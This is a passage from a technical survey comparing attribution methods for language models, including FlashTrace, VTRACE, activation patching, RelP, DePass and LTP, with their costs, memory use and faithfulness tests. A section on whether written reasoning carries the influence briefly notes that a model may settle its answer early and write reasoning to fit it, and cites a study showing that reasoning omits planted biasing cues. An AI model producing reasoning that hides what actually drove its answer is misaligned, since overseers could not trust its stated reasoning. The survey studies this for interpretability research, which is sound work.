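FlashTrace's speedup of over 130 times is relative to IFR run in a loop, on a 100-token prompt with a 5,000-token target. FlashTrace took under 20 seconds and looped IFR took over 38 minutes. The advantage mostly disappears when the target is short. On HotpotQA with 4,096 tokens, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds, IFR 12.7 and AttnLRP 2.6. The speedup also doesn't apply to every alternative, since a summed gradient for the 5,000-token target would take about a second on the GPU assumed here.

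Pan and colleagues add that FlashTrace works best when the evidence is in a few clear places. When many tokens each contribute a little, it gives each a small score and can miss important ones, and it sometimes scores formatting or connective words too high.

### Adding up every path

VTRACE doesn't need a fixed number of hops. Yuan and colleagues published it in September 2026 for models that reason about images, where the sources are image patches as well as words. It starts with a matrix W, whose entry for each pair of tokens i and j measures how closely the information that attention moves from i to j aligns with attention's whole update at j, averaged over the layers. VTRACE keeps only positive values and divides the matrix by its largest entry.

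W contains direct contributions. W² contains the contributions that pass through one intermediate token, W³ those that pass through two, and so on. The sum over all paths has a simple form:

R = W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹ − I

The series ends because information moves only forward through the text, so no path can be longer than the text. With the assumed shares as the entries for the three steps about Lea's birth year, R contains all four prompt scores from the bottom row of the table. VTRACE then scores each token as its outgoing total to the target in R times (1 + its incoming total). Finally, it runs the model three more times, once each with the image, the question, and both blanked out, and uses the results to put image and text scores on the same scale.

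Unlike FlashTrace's scores, these scores aren't shares of a total. Dividing by the largest entry doesn't make a token's incoming contributions add up to 1, so many paths with small contributions can add up to a large score. If every entry of W were 0.01 and there were 1,000 tokens between a source and the target, the direct contribution would be 0.01, but the sum over all paths would be about 210. The ranking may still be good, but the numbers are hard to interpret.

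Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven methods, including FlashTrace, on six visual reasoning benchmarks with Qwen3-VL-8B. In deletion tests on images and text together, VTRACE scored 18% lower (better) on average than the strongest baseline. Following longer paths improved the deletion score from 0.273 to 0.187. It also raised the image's share of the credit for the answer, from 0.7% with direct contributions only to 1.6% with paths of up to two links, 6.2% with up to eight and 8.5% with all paths.

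This seems to contradict the finding that extra hops hardly matter on MorehopQA. The tasks and models differ, and VTRACE's direct matrix is a weak starting point. By itself it did worse than IFR, so adding longer paths had more room to improve it. But IFR also improved when Yuan and colleagues added up all paths for its scores, provided that longer paths got less weight. One hop is therefore probably not enough in general.

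### Scoring each step as the model writes

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* attributes each reasoning step while the model writes the next one. Its method, vStream, works much like AT2 and learns one coefficient per attention head, but its sources are regions of an image. A separate vision model divides the image into 16 to 128 regions, such as objects or blocks of text. Training uses as many examples and random removals as AT2's and takes about 4.5 hours on one GPU.

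During generation, the model passes its attention weights to a background process. When a sentence or other step ends, this process averages the weights for each region and applies the coefficients. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this took 0.024 seconds per ten tokens, while AttnLRP took 2.6 seconds. The predicted effects of hiding regions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effects, compared with 0.71 for AttnLRP and 0.40 for raw attention.

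*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* also used the step-by-step scores to look for failing reasoning. In wrong answers, the model's reliance shifted more between regions of the image. An index of this shifting predicted failure moderately well after 30% of the reasoning, with an AUC of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

vStream measures how much each step relies directly on the image, with the earlier steps held fixed. If a model reads a number off a chart in step 2 and uses it in step 9, step 9 gets a low score for the chart. That is accurate for step 9, but the scores can't show that the answer depended on the chart by way of step 2. AT2 can also take a model's intermediate thoughts as sources for its answer, which would supply part of the missing link.

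### What each method stores

The memory that these methods need depends more on how they handle attention weights than on how they trace the score. For the example of 16,384 tokens:

| Method | What it stores | Growth | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed gradient with checkpointing | Residual stream per layer, and one layer's activations | With length | 6.3 GB |
| FlashTrace with stored attention | Attention weights of all layers | With length squared | 550 GB |
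| FlashTrace with recomputed attention | Residual stream before and after each attention block | With length | about 9 GB |
| VTRACE's matrix | One number per pair of tokens | With length squared | 1.1 GB |
| Streaming, with prompt tokens as sources | One number per head, prompt token and step | With prompt length times number of steps | 3.4 GB |

FlashTrace works through the layers in order, so it can recompute each layer's attention weights and then discard them. With Qwen3-4B and 2,048 tokens, this reduced peak memory from 35.4 to 13.4 GiB and increased the time by 42%.

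VTRACE's published algorithm also takes the stored attention weights of all layers as input, which would again be 550 GB here. It could instead build W one layer at a time. Yuan and colleagues measured 31 GB for VTRACE at about 3,000 tokens, compared with 87 GB for AttnLRP. Once W exists, explaining more targets takes little extra time. Explaining every generated token instead of one span increased the time from 0.24 to 0.26 seconds. But at 131,072 tokens, W alone would take 69 GB, and R would take another 69 GB. R isn't necessary, because the incoming and outgoing totals can each be found by solving one triangular system of equations.

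The streaming figure is an adaptation, since vStream scores images. With 256 image tokens as sources, the same 200 steps would take about 0.1 GB. Software that discards each step's weights after scoring that step would need even less, and its memory use wouldn't grow with the length of the reasoning.

### Does the written reasoning carry the influence?

Tracing a score through the reasoning assumes that the prompt influences the answer through the text of the reasoning, and that each step passes on whatever it took from the prompt. That assumption let us multiply 0.9 by 0.4 in the example. But a step may take a fact from one sentence and its wording from another, and the answer may use only the fact. A model may also determine its answer early and then generate reasoning that fits it. Later tokens would still attend to these steps, and the steps would still receive a score, even if changing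 them did not change the answer.

The main support for the assumption comes from the deletion tests. Pan and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both keep the model's response fixed, damage the prompt, and measure how much less likely the response becomes. A good result shows that the top-ranked tokens made the model more likely to write this response, but not that their influence on the answer went through the reasoning. Most of the response is reasoning, so the answer hardly affects the measurement. The comparison with exhaustive tracing can't test the assumption either, because exhaustive tracing relies on it too. Pan and colleagues describe their scores as measuring how much information flows from a source, rather than a direct causal effect.

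Yuan and colleagues offer somewhat more evidence. Rankings based on longer paths did better in both deletion and restoration tests, for both images and text. They also trained Qwen3-VL-4B with extra weight on the 40% of response tokens that VTRACE scored highest. The model averaged 65.3 over eight benchmarks, compared with 64.0 after ordinary training. This suggests that VTRACE finds tokens that matter, though a comparison with randomly chosen tokens would strengthen the evidence.

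They also report evidence against the assumption. VTRACE can miss important parts of an image when the written reasoning doesn't clearly reflect them. They cite Balasubramanian and colleagues, who planted biasing cues in the inputs of vision-language models and found that the models' reasoning mentioned subtle visual cues less often than explicit textual ones.

A more direct test would be to change a step and let the model continue. If we replace 1960 with 1970 in step 2 and the model then answers "1965", the step influenced the answer. To test a sentence in the prompt, we could delete it and let the model reason again from the start. Sampled reasoning varies, so each deletion needs several runs. Generating 8,192 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B takes roughly 45 seconds per run on a GPU that reads 3 TB of memory per second, so this test is practical for the top few sentences but not for all 400.

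## What does it cost to attribute internal components?

The methods so far have scored pieces of text, which shows what an answer depended on but not how the model used it. In the example of the medicine leaflet, a high score for the sentence about adults shows where the wrong dose came from. Scores for the model's internal parts could show which attention heads retrieved the number. Someone could then switch those heads off and see whether the model still makes the same mistake with other leaflets.

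Attributing outputs to internal components is difficult because a model has so many of them. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads and 458,752 feed-forward neurons, while the running example has 400 sentences. Each neuron also has a separate activation at every token, so the 8,704 tokens of prompt and answer produce 4.0 billion neuron activations that could each receive a score.

### One run for each component

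Activation patching tests a component by overwriting its activation and running the rest of the model again. The replacement usually comes from a second prompt that differs from the first in one respect. A common test task is indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt "Then, Marc and Anna went to the park. Marc gave a ball to" should lead to "Anna", and swapping the two names throughout should lead to "Marc". If the target is the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Marc", then

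effect of a component = target with its activation from the swapped prompt − target in the original run

A strongly negative effect means the component helped the model choose "Anna". When there is no natural second prompt, as with the report in the running example, the component's value can be replaced with zero. But some components are never close to zero in normal use, so setting them to zero can put the model in an unnatural state.

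At 0.4 seconds per pass, patching every head in the running example takes 7 minutes and patching every neuron takes 51 hours. Patching each neuron at each token separately would take 50 years. A patched run can start at the component's own layer, because the earlier layers are unchanged, but this only halves the time on average.

Patching one component at a time has the same weakness as leave-one-out. If two heads both copy "Anna", replacing only one of them may change the output little. A complete account would need a run for every subset of components, which is infeasible even for the heads alone.

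### Direct effects on the logit

Direct logit attribution needs no extra runs, and it works for single components as it does for whole blocks. For a neuron,

score = activation × (neuron's output weights · token's output vector)

A head's score is the dot product of its output with the same token vector.

Direct logit attribution misses effects that pass through later layers, which is a severe limitation for components. A component writes only to the residual stream at its own position, so its output at an earlier token has no direct effect on the next prediction. The method therefore assigns zero to nearly everything the model computes while reading the report.

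### Estimating patches from a gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates the effect of every patch at once:

estimate = (activation on the swapped prompt − activation on the original) · gradient of the target

Attribution patching takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. With checkpointing, the running example would take 1.6 seconds. The method is input-times-gradient with a second prompt as the baseline, so it is subject to the noise of gradients in deep networks. It also assumes that the gradient stays constant as the activations change from their values on one prompt to their values on the other.

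That assumption can fail within a single neuron. Suppose patching a head lowers the input to a later neuron's gate from 1 to −5. SiLU then falls from 0.73 to −0.03, a change of −0.76. The slope of SiLU at 1 is 0.93, so the gradient estimate of the change is −5.6, about seven times too large.

Relevance patching (RelP; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation and keeps the rest of the formula. It treats normalisation scales and attention weights as constants, halves the contribution of gates, and needs the same number of passes. In the example above, its rule for SiLU would predict −4.4, which is still far too large, so any improvement must come mainly from reducing noise across many layers.

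A comparison of attribution patching and RelP with exact patching used 100 pairs of IOI prompts and eight models with up to 7 billion weights. For the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's advantage was greatest for these outputs and for the residual stream. However, like CP-LRP, RelP gives no credit to a head that affects the output only by changing later heads' attention patterns.

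### Splitting the forward pass

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, avoided gradients altogether. DePass writes each vector in the residual stream as a sum of parts, one for each component or token under study, and carries the parts forward separately. It holds the attention weights and normalisation scales at their original values, so attention acts on each part independently. Each neuron also keeps its original activation, and DePass divides the neuron's output among the parts:

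share of part m = exp(a(m)) / sum of exp(a) over all parts

where a(m) is the dot product of part m with the neuron's input weights. At the end, the parts add up exactly to the model's final vector, and the dot product of each part with the token's output vector is its score.

If two parts have dot products of 2 and 1, they get 73% and 27% of the neuron's output. Because of the exponential, a part with a dot product of zero still gets a share, which is awkward when there are many parts. If one part has a dot product of 5 and 8,191 others have zero, the part that activated the neuron gets only 1.8% of the neuron's output. That division is hard to defend, even though the shares still sum exactly to the output.

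DePass can attribute more than logits. Hong and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise untruthful states inside the model, then used DePass to find the prompt tokens that pushed the model towards them. On CounterFact, a set of factual completions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 60.6% of the time unaided and 3.3% of the time when the prompt contained a false statement. Masking the tokens that DePass identified raised accuracy to 59.2%, compared with 16.0% for an earlier method, TACS. DePass did better than TACS in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

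With the 1,024 heads as parts, DePass's vectors for just one layer of the running example would take 73 GB, so it must process the components in groups. Jantsch and colleagues count one pass per group, but larger groups don't save much computation, because a pass with 100 parts does roughly 100 times the work. In Jantsch and colleagues' timings, DePass took about as long as activation patching.

### Sending the target backwards

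Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) also freezes the network, but carries the target backwards instead of carrying the components forwards. Suppose that, with everything frozen, the later layers multiply a component's output x by a matrix F, and that t is the output vector of the target token. The component's contribution to the logit is then

(F x) · t = x · (Fᵀ t)

The left side needs a new calculation for each x. On the right, Fᵀt is the same for every component that writes at that point in the network, so LTP computes it once and calls it the effective target. For example, if Fᵀt is (2, 7), a component that writes (3, 1) contributes 13 and one that writes (0, 2) contributes 14.

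For a SwiGLU transformer, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model once and keep the activations.
2. Start with the output vector of the target token, at the position that predicts it.
3. Carry this vector back through the last feed-forward block, and add the result to the vector itself, because the residual stream also bypasses the block.
4. Do the same with the attention block, then repeat for each earlier layer.
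5. Take the dot product of each component's output with the effective target at the place where the component writes.

Step 3 splits each neuron into two paths. Let s be the gate's input, v the value that the gate multiplies, and λ the dot product of the neuron's output weights with the effective target. The two paths send back

value path = w_up × SiLU(s) × λ

gate path = w_gate × (SiLU(s) / s) × v × λ

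where w_up and w_gate are the neuron's input weights, rescaled by the frozen normalisation. Each path by itself would pass back the neuron's whole contribution, so LTP multiplies the paths by weights that add up to 1, by default a half each.

An attention head has three paths. The value path sends the target back to the tokens that the head read from, in proportion to the attention weights. The query and key paths account for why the head attended to them. They depend on how much the target would change if one attention score rose:

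sensitivity(i, j) = weight(i, j) × [ value(j) − average value at i ] · λ(i)

Here λ(i) is the effective target at position i after passing back through the head's output matrix, and the average is weighted by attention. If token j's value contributes more to the target than the average does, attending to it more would raise the logit. The query path sends this sensitivity to the attending token, and the key path sends it to the token it attends to. The default weights are a half for values and a quarter each for queries and keys.

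With these defaults, the rules match AttnLRP's except for the small stabilising constant ε. LTP adds the freedom to change the weights and a much broader test on components. ICML 2026 lists the work by Jantsch, Koh and colleagues as *Dual Path Attribution*.

Like AttnLRP, LTP loses exact conservation at the softmax. Jantsch and colleagues measured a loss of about 2.3% per layer, which would compound to about half over 32 layers. On 200 factual prompts, the summed token scores differed from the logit by an average of 73% of the logit, compared with 101% for input-times-gradient, as expected of scores that cancel to zero. Giving the value path all the weight in attention would restore conservation, but on IOI doing so reduced LTP's component score from 88 to 29.

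### How good are the component scores?

Jantsch and colleagues ranked all heads and neurons, then zeroed the top-ranked ones in one test and kept only those in another. The table shows the area under the answer's probability curve in the second test minus the area in the first, with the answer's original probability set to 100. Known 1000 is a set of factual completions.

| Model and task | LTP | Attribution patching | Heads ranked by size of activation |
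|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Known 1000 | 123.5 | 81.4 | 92.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 86.9 | 84.4 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, IOI | 54.9 | 32.3 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Known 1000 | 187.6 | 51.7 | 70.0 |
| GPT-2 Large, Known 1000 | 191.1 | 230.7 | 60.4 |
| GPT-2 Large, IOI | 112.3 | 142.0 | 75.3 |

Scores can exceed 100 because removing components that oppose an answer makes it more likely than before. LTP came first in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Its losses on IOI to a ranking by activation size are a concern because that ranking doesn't use the target. The baselines did not include AttnLRP, the method most similar to LTP.

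The GPT-2 Large results also complicate the case for RelP. Attribution patching did best on both tests, although Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found almost no correlation between its estimates and exact patching on the same model. Their experiment compared estimates for whole feed-forward blocks with the effects of swapping names, while the two tests ranked heads and single neurons and set them to zero. An approximation that fails in one of these experiments can evidently do well in the other.

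A direct comparison with exact patching is more convincing. On 200 IOI prompts, LTP's scores for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B correlated at 0.80 with the patching effects, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, but about 900 of them had almost no effect, so their order means little. The rank correlation among the remaining heads was 0.905.

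LTP explains a single logit, so it misses heads that make "Anna" more likely only by lowering the logit for "Marc". Starting from the difference between the two tokens' output vectors would include these heads. The effect of the path weights depends on the task. Moving most of a neuron's weight from the value path to the gate path raised the IOI score from 88 to 153, but equal weights worked about as well as any for scoring input tokens in film reviews.

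On Llama-3.1-8B, Jantsch and colleagues measured these total times and peak memory:

| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | Peak memory on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 5.0 s | 129 s | 17.5 GB |
| Activation patching | 14.9 s | 5,371 s | 15.6 GB |
| DePass | 14.9 s | 5,452 s | 17.2 GB |

The speedup on the longer SQuAD texts is about 40-fold. These runs can't have covered every head and neuron, because patching all of them for even one short prompt would take more than 15 seconds. The speedup would be much larger for a complete set of scores.

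Memory could become a problem on longer texts. The published algorithm keeps the attention weights of every layer, which would take 137 GB for the prompt in the running example. Since the default rules match AttnLRP's, rescaling derivatives around a fused kernel, as LXT does, should avoid this memory use.

### Learning which components to keep

All these methods score components separately, even though people often want a small set that can produce the behaviour together. *Matryoshka attribution*, published in September 2026, learns such sets by gradient descent. It uses pairs of prompts like those for IOI, and each training step works as follows:

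1. Draw a pair of prompts and a random number k of components to keep.
2. Turn the current scores into a mask between 0 and 1 for each component, using sigmoid(score + c). Choose c so that the masks add up to k.
3. Run the model on the first prompt. Each component's output is a mixture of its own activation and its activation on the second prompt, with the mask as the share of its own.
4. Measure how strongly the model still prefers the right answer, and adjust the scores with a backward pass.

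For example, with scores of 2, 0, 0 and −2 and k = 2, the masks are 0.88, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.12. With k = 1, all the masks shrink, but their order stays the same. One set of scores therefore gives nested sets, from the smallest to the whole model.

Training takes 500 backward passes to rank heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and 5,000 to rank neurons or the connections between components. With prompts as long as the running example, 500 passes would take about 13 minutes and 5,000 about 2.2 hours. The resulting ranking applies to a task rather than a single answer, and training requires a dataset of suitable prompt pairs. This is a reasonable amount of compute for studying a task, because the gradient methods in the same tests also averaged over 100 to 1,000 examples.

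The tests used 12 combinations of model and task from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They kept the top-ranked components unchanged and replaced the activations of all others with those from the second prompt. "Strength" is the share of the original logit difference that remains, averaged over kept sets of different sizes. "Compactness" is the share of prompts on which the model still prefers the right answer, giving more weight to small sets.

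| Method, ranking heads and feed-forward blocks | Strength | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Exact patching, one component at a time | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 points | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Exact patching ranked below two methods that are supposed to approximate it, so component scores should not be judged only by how closely they agree with it. RelP did surprisingly badly. On IOI with GPT-2 Small, its strength was 0.25, about the same as a random ordering, while AttnLRP scored 1.40. Letting gradients flow through RelP's attention weights raised its average only to 0.85, so freezing those weights explains only part of the gap. The scores from good and bad methods differed mostly on feed-forward blocks and much less on attention heads.

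Matryoshka attribution has a larger advantage for finer components. For neurons, its average strength was 6.2, compared with 1.6 for AttnLRP and 1.5 for Integrated Gradients. But a strength of 6.2 means that keeping only the selected components makes the preference for the right answer several times as strong as in the full model, because the method has learned to leave out components that weaken this preference. The training rewards this exaggeration of the model's behaviour. On compactness, which can't exceed 1, Integrated Gradients scored slightly higher for neurons, with 0.60 compared with 0.56 for Matryoshka attribution.

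The learning itself clearly matters. The first training step is, on average, a form of Integrated Gradients. A version that never used its updated scores reached a strength of only 1.33 for heads and blocks. Later steps compute gradients in a model where low-scoring components are already partly replaced, so they can reflect how the remaining components work together.

The options compare as follows at the length of the running example, with full passes and with checkpointing for backward methods:

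| Method | 1,024 heads | 458,752 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| LTP or AttnLRP | 1.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Attribution patching or RelP | 1.6 s | 1.6 s |
| Matryoshka attribution, for a whole task | 13 min | 2.2 hours |
| Activation patching | 7 min | 51 hours |

### Ice bears in the candy store

Achtibat and colleagues show how to use such scores on a single output. They gave Phi-1.5, a small language model, the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", and it predicted "Arctic". A backward pass with AttnLRP scored all the feed-forward neurons, and neuron 3948 in layer 17 stood out.

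To find out what this neuron does, they collected the Wikipedia sentences that activated it most, which were about freezing temperatures and cold winters. They also compared its output weights with the vocabulary, as in direct logit attribution, and found that it promoted words such as "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing". In the same way, they used the prompt "Children love to eat sugar and" to find neuron 5687 in layer 18, which promotes words about sweets.

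They then switched off the cold neuron, strongly amplified the sweet one, and ran the model on "Ice bears live in the". The model continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying another neuron in layer 17, one that responds to dryness and sand, changed the answer to "desert".

These interventions show that the neurons can change the output in the way their descriptions suggest, but they are weaker evidence that the original scores were right. The candy-store result combines two changes, and a strongly amplified neuron might determine the output even if it hadn't contributed to the original answer. A better check of neuron 3948's score would be to switch off that neuron alone, measure how far the probability of "Arctic" falls, and repeat this with some low-scoring neurons for comparison. In the running example, patching the 50 highest-scoring neurons and 50 random ones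 would take 40 seconds.

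## Are the cheap explanations faithful to the model?

We can test a high-scoring neuron's score by switching the neuron off and watching the output, and the same kind of test works for tokens. These tests measure faithfulness, not plausibility, which is how right an attribution looks to a reader. Sarpong and Commey cite Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued that language researchers often confuse the two. For example, a heatmap that highlights "French" in the example about Anna looks plausible whether or not the model used that word.

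### Removing tokens in order

The most common test of faithfulness, which Achtibat and colleagues used for AttnLRP, measures the area between two removal curves. If an explanation is faithful, removing the highest-scoring tokens first should ruin the prediction quickly, while removing the lowest-scoring tokens first should leave it intact until many are gone.

Here is the calculation for the four scored words in "Anna speaks French. Marc speaks Dutch. Anna speaks". It uses the earlier leave-one-out scores (5.2 for "French", 0.8 for the last "Anna", 0.4 for the first "Anna" and −0.06 for "Dutch") and assumed probabilities of "French" after more than one word is removed.

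| Words removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average of the last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score first | 90% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 4% | 1.4% |
| Lowest score first | 90% | 96% | 94% | 85% | 4% | 69.8% |

The area between the curves is 68.4 points. If a second method wrongly ranked the last "Anna" above "French", its averages would be 11.5% and 49.3%, and its area would be about 38 points. A random ranking gets zero on average, because every order is as likely as its reverse.

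Jantsch and colleagues test tokens the same way as components. Disruption is the answer's average probability as they replace the top-ranked tokens with zero vectors, and recovery is its average probability when they keep only those tokens. Keeping only the top tokens means removing all the others, so recovery minus disruption is again essentially the area between the curves.

### Predicting the effect of a removal

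Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two tests that need fewer runs. One is the top-k drop, the fall in the answer's log-probability after deleting the k highest-scoring sources together. In the example, the top-1 drop is 5.2.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) covers all the scores and not only the highest. It takes several random removals, adds up the scores of the sources that remain in each, and computes the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities:

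| Words that remain | Sum of scores | Probability of "French" |
|---|---|---|
| "French", last "Anna" | 6.0 | 94% |
| "French", first "Anna", "Dutch" | 5.5 | 41% |
| Both "Anna"s, "Dutch" | 1.1 | 0.5% |
| First "Anna" | 0.4 | 3% |

The sums put the last two rows in the wrong order, so the rank correlation is 0.8 instead of 1. The mistake comes from "Dutch", which does little harm when "French" is present but a lot when "French" is removed.

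A related measure, infidelity, uses the squared error between the predicted and actual changes instead of their ranks. Sarpong and Commey point out that infidelity is a family of measures. It tests robustness to noise when the inputs are changed by small random amounts, and the effect of removing inputs when a few are set to zero.

### Comparing with a marked answer

The last kind of test checks, without removing anything, whether the high scores fall on the words that annotators marked as the answer, as in the SQuAD tests of AttnLRP. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this measures plausibility, because the model may also have used other words.

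For one answer in the running example, at 0.4 seconds per full pass, the tests compare as follows:

| Test | Extra passes | Time | Same runs usable for every method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal curves, one token at a time | about 16,400 | 1.8 hours | No |
| Removal curves, in steps of 5% | 40 | 16 s | No |
| Top-k drop | 1 | 0.4 s | No |
| LDS with 32 random removals | 32, half as long | 6–7 s | Yes |
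| Marked answers | 0 | – | – |

Comparing ten methods on 1,000 answers of this length, in steps of 5%, would take 44 hours on one GPU for the 8B model and about nine times as long, over two weeks, for a 70B model. A laboratory can manage that, but the time required helps to explain why most published tests use short texts. Some also use very few texts. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares methods on six models but only seven prompts, which is hardly enough to rank the methods.

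### AtMan: first in one paper, below random in another

In their own tests, Deiseroth and colleagues found AtMan the most accurate method on SQuAD. A year later, Achtibat and colleagues reported that AtMan did worse than random scores on IMDB film reviews. The table compares the two papers' results. The first column is mean average precision, which measures how well high scores coincide with the marked answer. The next two are areas between removal curves, and the last two again compare the scores with marked answers.

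| Method | SQuAD, GPT-J (2023) | IMDB, Llama 2-7B (2024) | Wikipedia, Llama 2-7B (2024) | SQuAD, Mixtral: top token in answer (2024) | SQuAD, Mixtral: overlap (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtMan | 73.7 | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| AttnLRP | – | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 49.5 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Input-times-gradient | 51.7 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
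| Random | – | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The two papers don't really contradict each other, because AtMan also does well on SQuAD in the second and its lead in the first was small. The 2021 method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf reached 72.7.

Most of the difference comes from the task. A SQuAD answer is a short phrase that the model copies from the passage. In the 2023 test, the marked answers averaged 3.4 tokens in passages of 153. Suppressing attention to those tokens makes the answer much less likely, while suppressing almost anything else has little effect, so a method that suppresses one token at a time finds them easily. In a film review, the verdict is spread over many words. If a review contains "superb", "enjoyed" and "pretty good", suppressing any one of them changes little, so the resulting scores are mostly noise.

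AtMan's score of −0.20, with a reported uncertainty of 0.05, is too far below zero for noise to explain. One possible cause is that AtMan raises attention to a token, instead of suppressing it, when the token's attention score is negative. Achtibat and colleagues also left out the final softmax for every method except AtMan, which needs it, so AtMan explained a slightly different target.

The choice of metric accounts for the reversal on Mixtral, where AtMan beats AttnLRP on overlap but not on the top token. Overlap is the number of answer tokens with a positive score, divided by the number of tokens that are in the answer or have a positive score. Suppose the answer has three tokens. If one method gives positive scores to those three and its highest score to a token outside the answer, its overlap is 3/4 but its top token is wrong. If another method scores all three positively and ranks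 one of them first, but also gives small positive scores to five tokens in the question, its top token is right but its overlap is 3/8.

If the model used the question, the second method is more faithful, and its overlap score is lower for that reason. AtMan's higher overlap score is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. AtMan also loses this advantage on Flan-T5-XL, where AttnLRP scored 0.84 and AtMan 0.80.

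### Attention and gradients on Llama-3.1-8B

The comparison by Jantsch and colleagues is more useful for current models, because it applies one removal test to many methods on three tasks. The table shows recovery minus disruption on Llama-3.1-8B, with probabilities in percent:

| Method | Known 1000 (facts) | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
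| Attention, averaged over heads and layers | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Input-times-gradient | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The plain gradient is close to random on all three tasks. Averaged attention takes very little computation and almost matches LTP on SQuAD. It also comes second to LTP there with Llama 2-7B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B. So when the answer to a question appears in the text, attention is almost as good as LTP for finding where the answer came from.

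The results differ on IMDb, where LTP scores 30.2 and attention scores 11.5. Attention weights can't be negative, so a high weight doesn't show whether a word pushed the model toward or away from its verdict. One review in the paper calls a film "superb" but complains that a scene was cut too short. A model has to attend to both parts, but only the praise supports "positive". When the test keeps only the top-ranked words, attention's ranking includes words from both parts, whereas LTP can separate them. With only LTP's top words, the answer kept an average probability of 99.5%, compared with 91.4% for attention.

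This gap also depends on the model. Averaged attention outscored LTP by 31.9 to 26.3 on IMDb with Llama 2-7B, and DePass outscored it by 20.5 to 15.8 on Known 1000 with Qwen3-4B. LTP was the most faithful method in most of the results, but these two contradict Jantsch and colleagues' description of it as consistently the most faithful. The IMDb reviews were also short, at 200 to 500 characters.

Other results on gradients are less negative. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 cases where models had failed on realistic benchmarks for instructions, code, mathematics and agents, and perturbed the highest-scoring tokens until the failure went away. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with the gradient. The gradient still led to a fix in 96.7% of cases, compared with 100% for the other two. A noisy ranking can be good enough for debugging,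 where trying two more tokens adds little work.

### Unnatural inputs

A text in which half the words are zero vectors is unlike anything in the model's training data. If the answer then becomes less likely, that may be because the input is malformed rather than because the missing words mattered.

There is good evidence that this happens. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* compares how far a model's prediction moves when part of the input is removed with how far it moves when the whole input is zeroed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, removing some of the words according to random scores moved Llama-3.1-8B's prediction an average of 1.89 times as far as zeroing the whole input.

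Comparing a method with random removal only partly controls for the damage that removal does to the text, because removing some tokens does more damage than removing others. A method could beat random removal by finding the tokens that give the prompt its structure, such as those that mark where the question begins. Jantsch and colleagues therefore zero only words in the passage or review and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

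Deleting whole sentences, as ContextCite does, is a better remedy where it is possible. The remaining text is ordinary prose, except for an occasional pronoun whose noun was deleted. However, this test cannot measure the effect of single words.

A third approach is to reuse the attention weights from the undamaged text, so that the model can't redirect its attention in response to the gaps. *Faithfulness Evaluation* does this in a second version of its tests. When the test kept words according to their scores, input-times-gradient averaged 0.58 on Llama-3.1-8B, attention 0.57 and random 0.48, compared with 0.50, 0.49 and 0.43 in the ordinary version. The order is the same in both, which suggests that redirected attention isn't responsible for it. For components, LTP's scores for attention heads agreed well with exact patching, a check that doesn't use zeros.

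### Tests that resemble the method

No method can beat leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because leave-one-out picks the source whose removal causes the largest drop, which is what the test measures. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call it an oracle for this case. The LDS similarly favors ContextCite, which fits its scores to the same kind of random removals that the LDS uses. Sarpong and Commey give the general result that, for any chosen way of perturbing the input, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares fit to the perturbed outputs. A surrogate fitted to the perturbations used in such a test therefore scores best by construction.

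Whether this is a bias depends on what the scores are for. If a source's contribution is defined as the effect of removing it, then removal methods measure the right thing, and the tests show how closely a method that needs less compute approximates them. A good result for a method that uses one backward pass is then real evidence in its favor, because the method was not fitted to removals. The main risk is that the test and the method miss the same thing. For example, top-1 drop gives no credit for finding one of two copies of a fact, although top-2 drop does if the method ranks both copies highly.

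Similar tests are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that tracing scores through a model's reasoning won all 40 comparisons, which covered five underlying methods, two models, two datasets and two measures. Both measures assume that removing important words makes the original output less likely, so an error in that assumption would undermine all 40 results.

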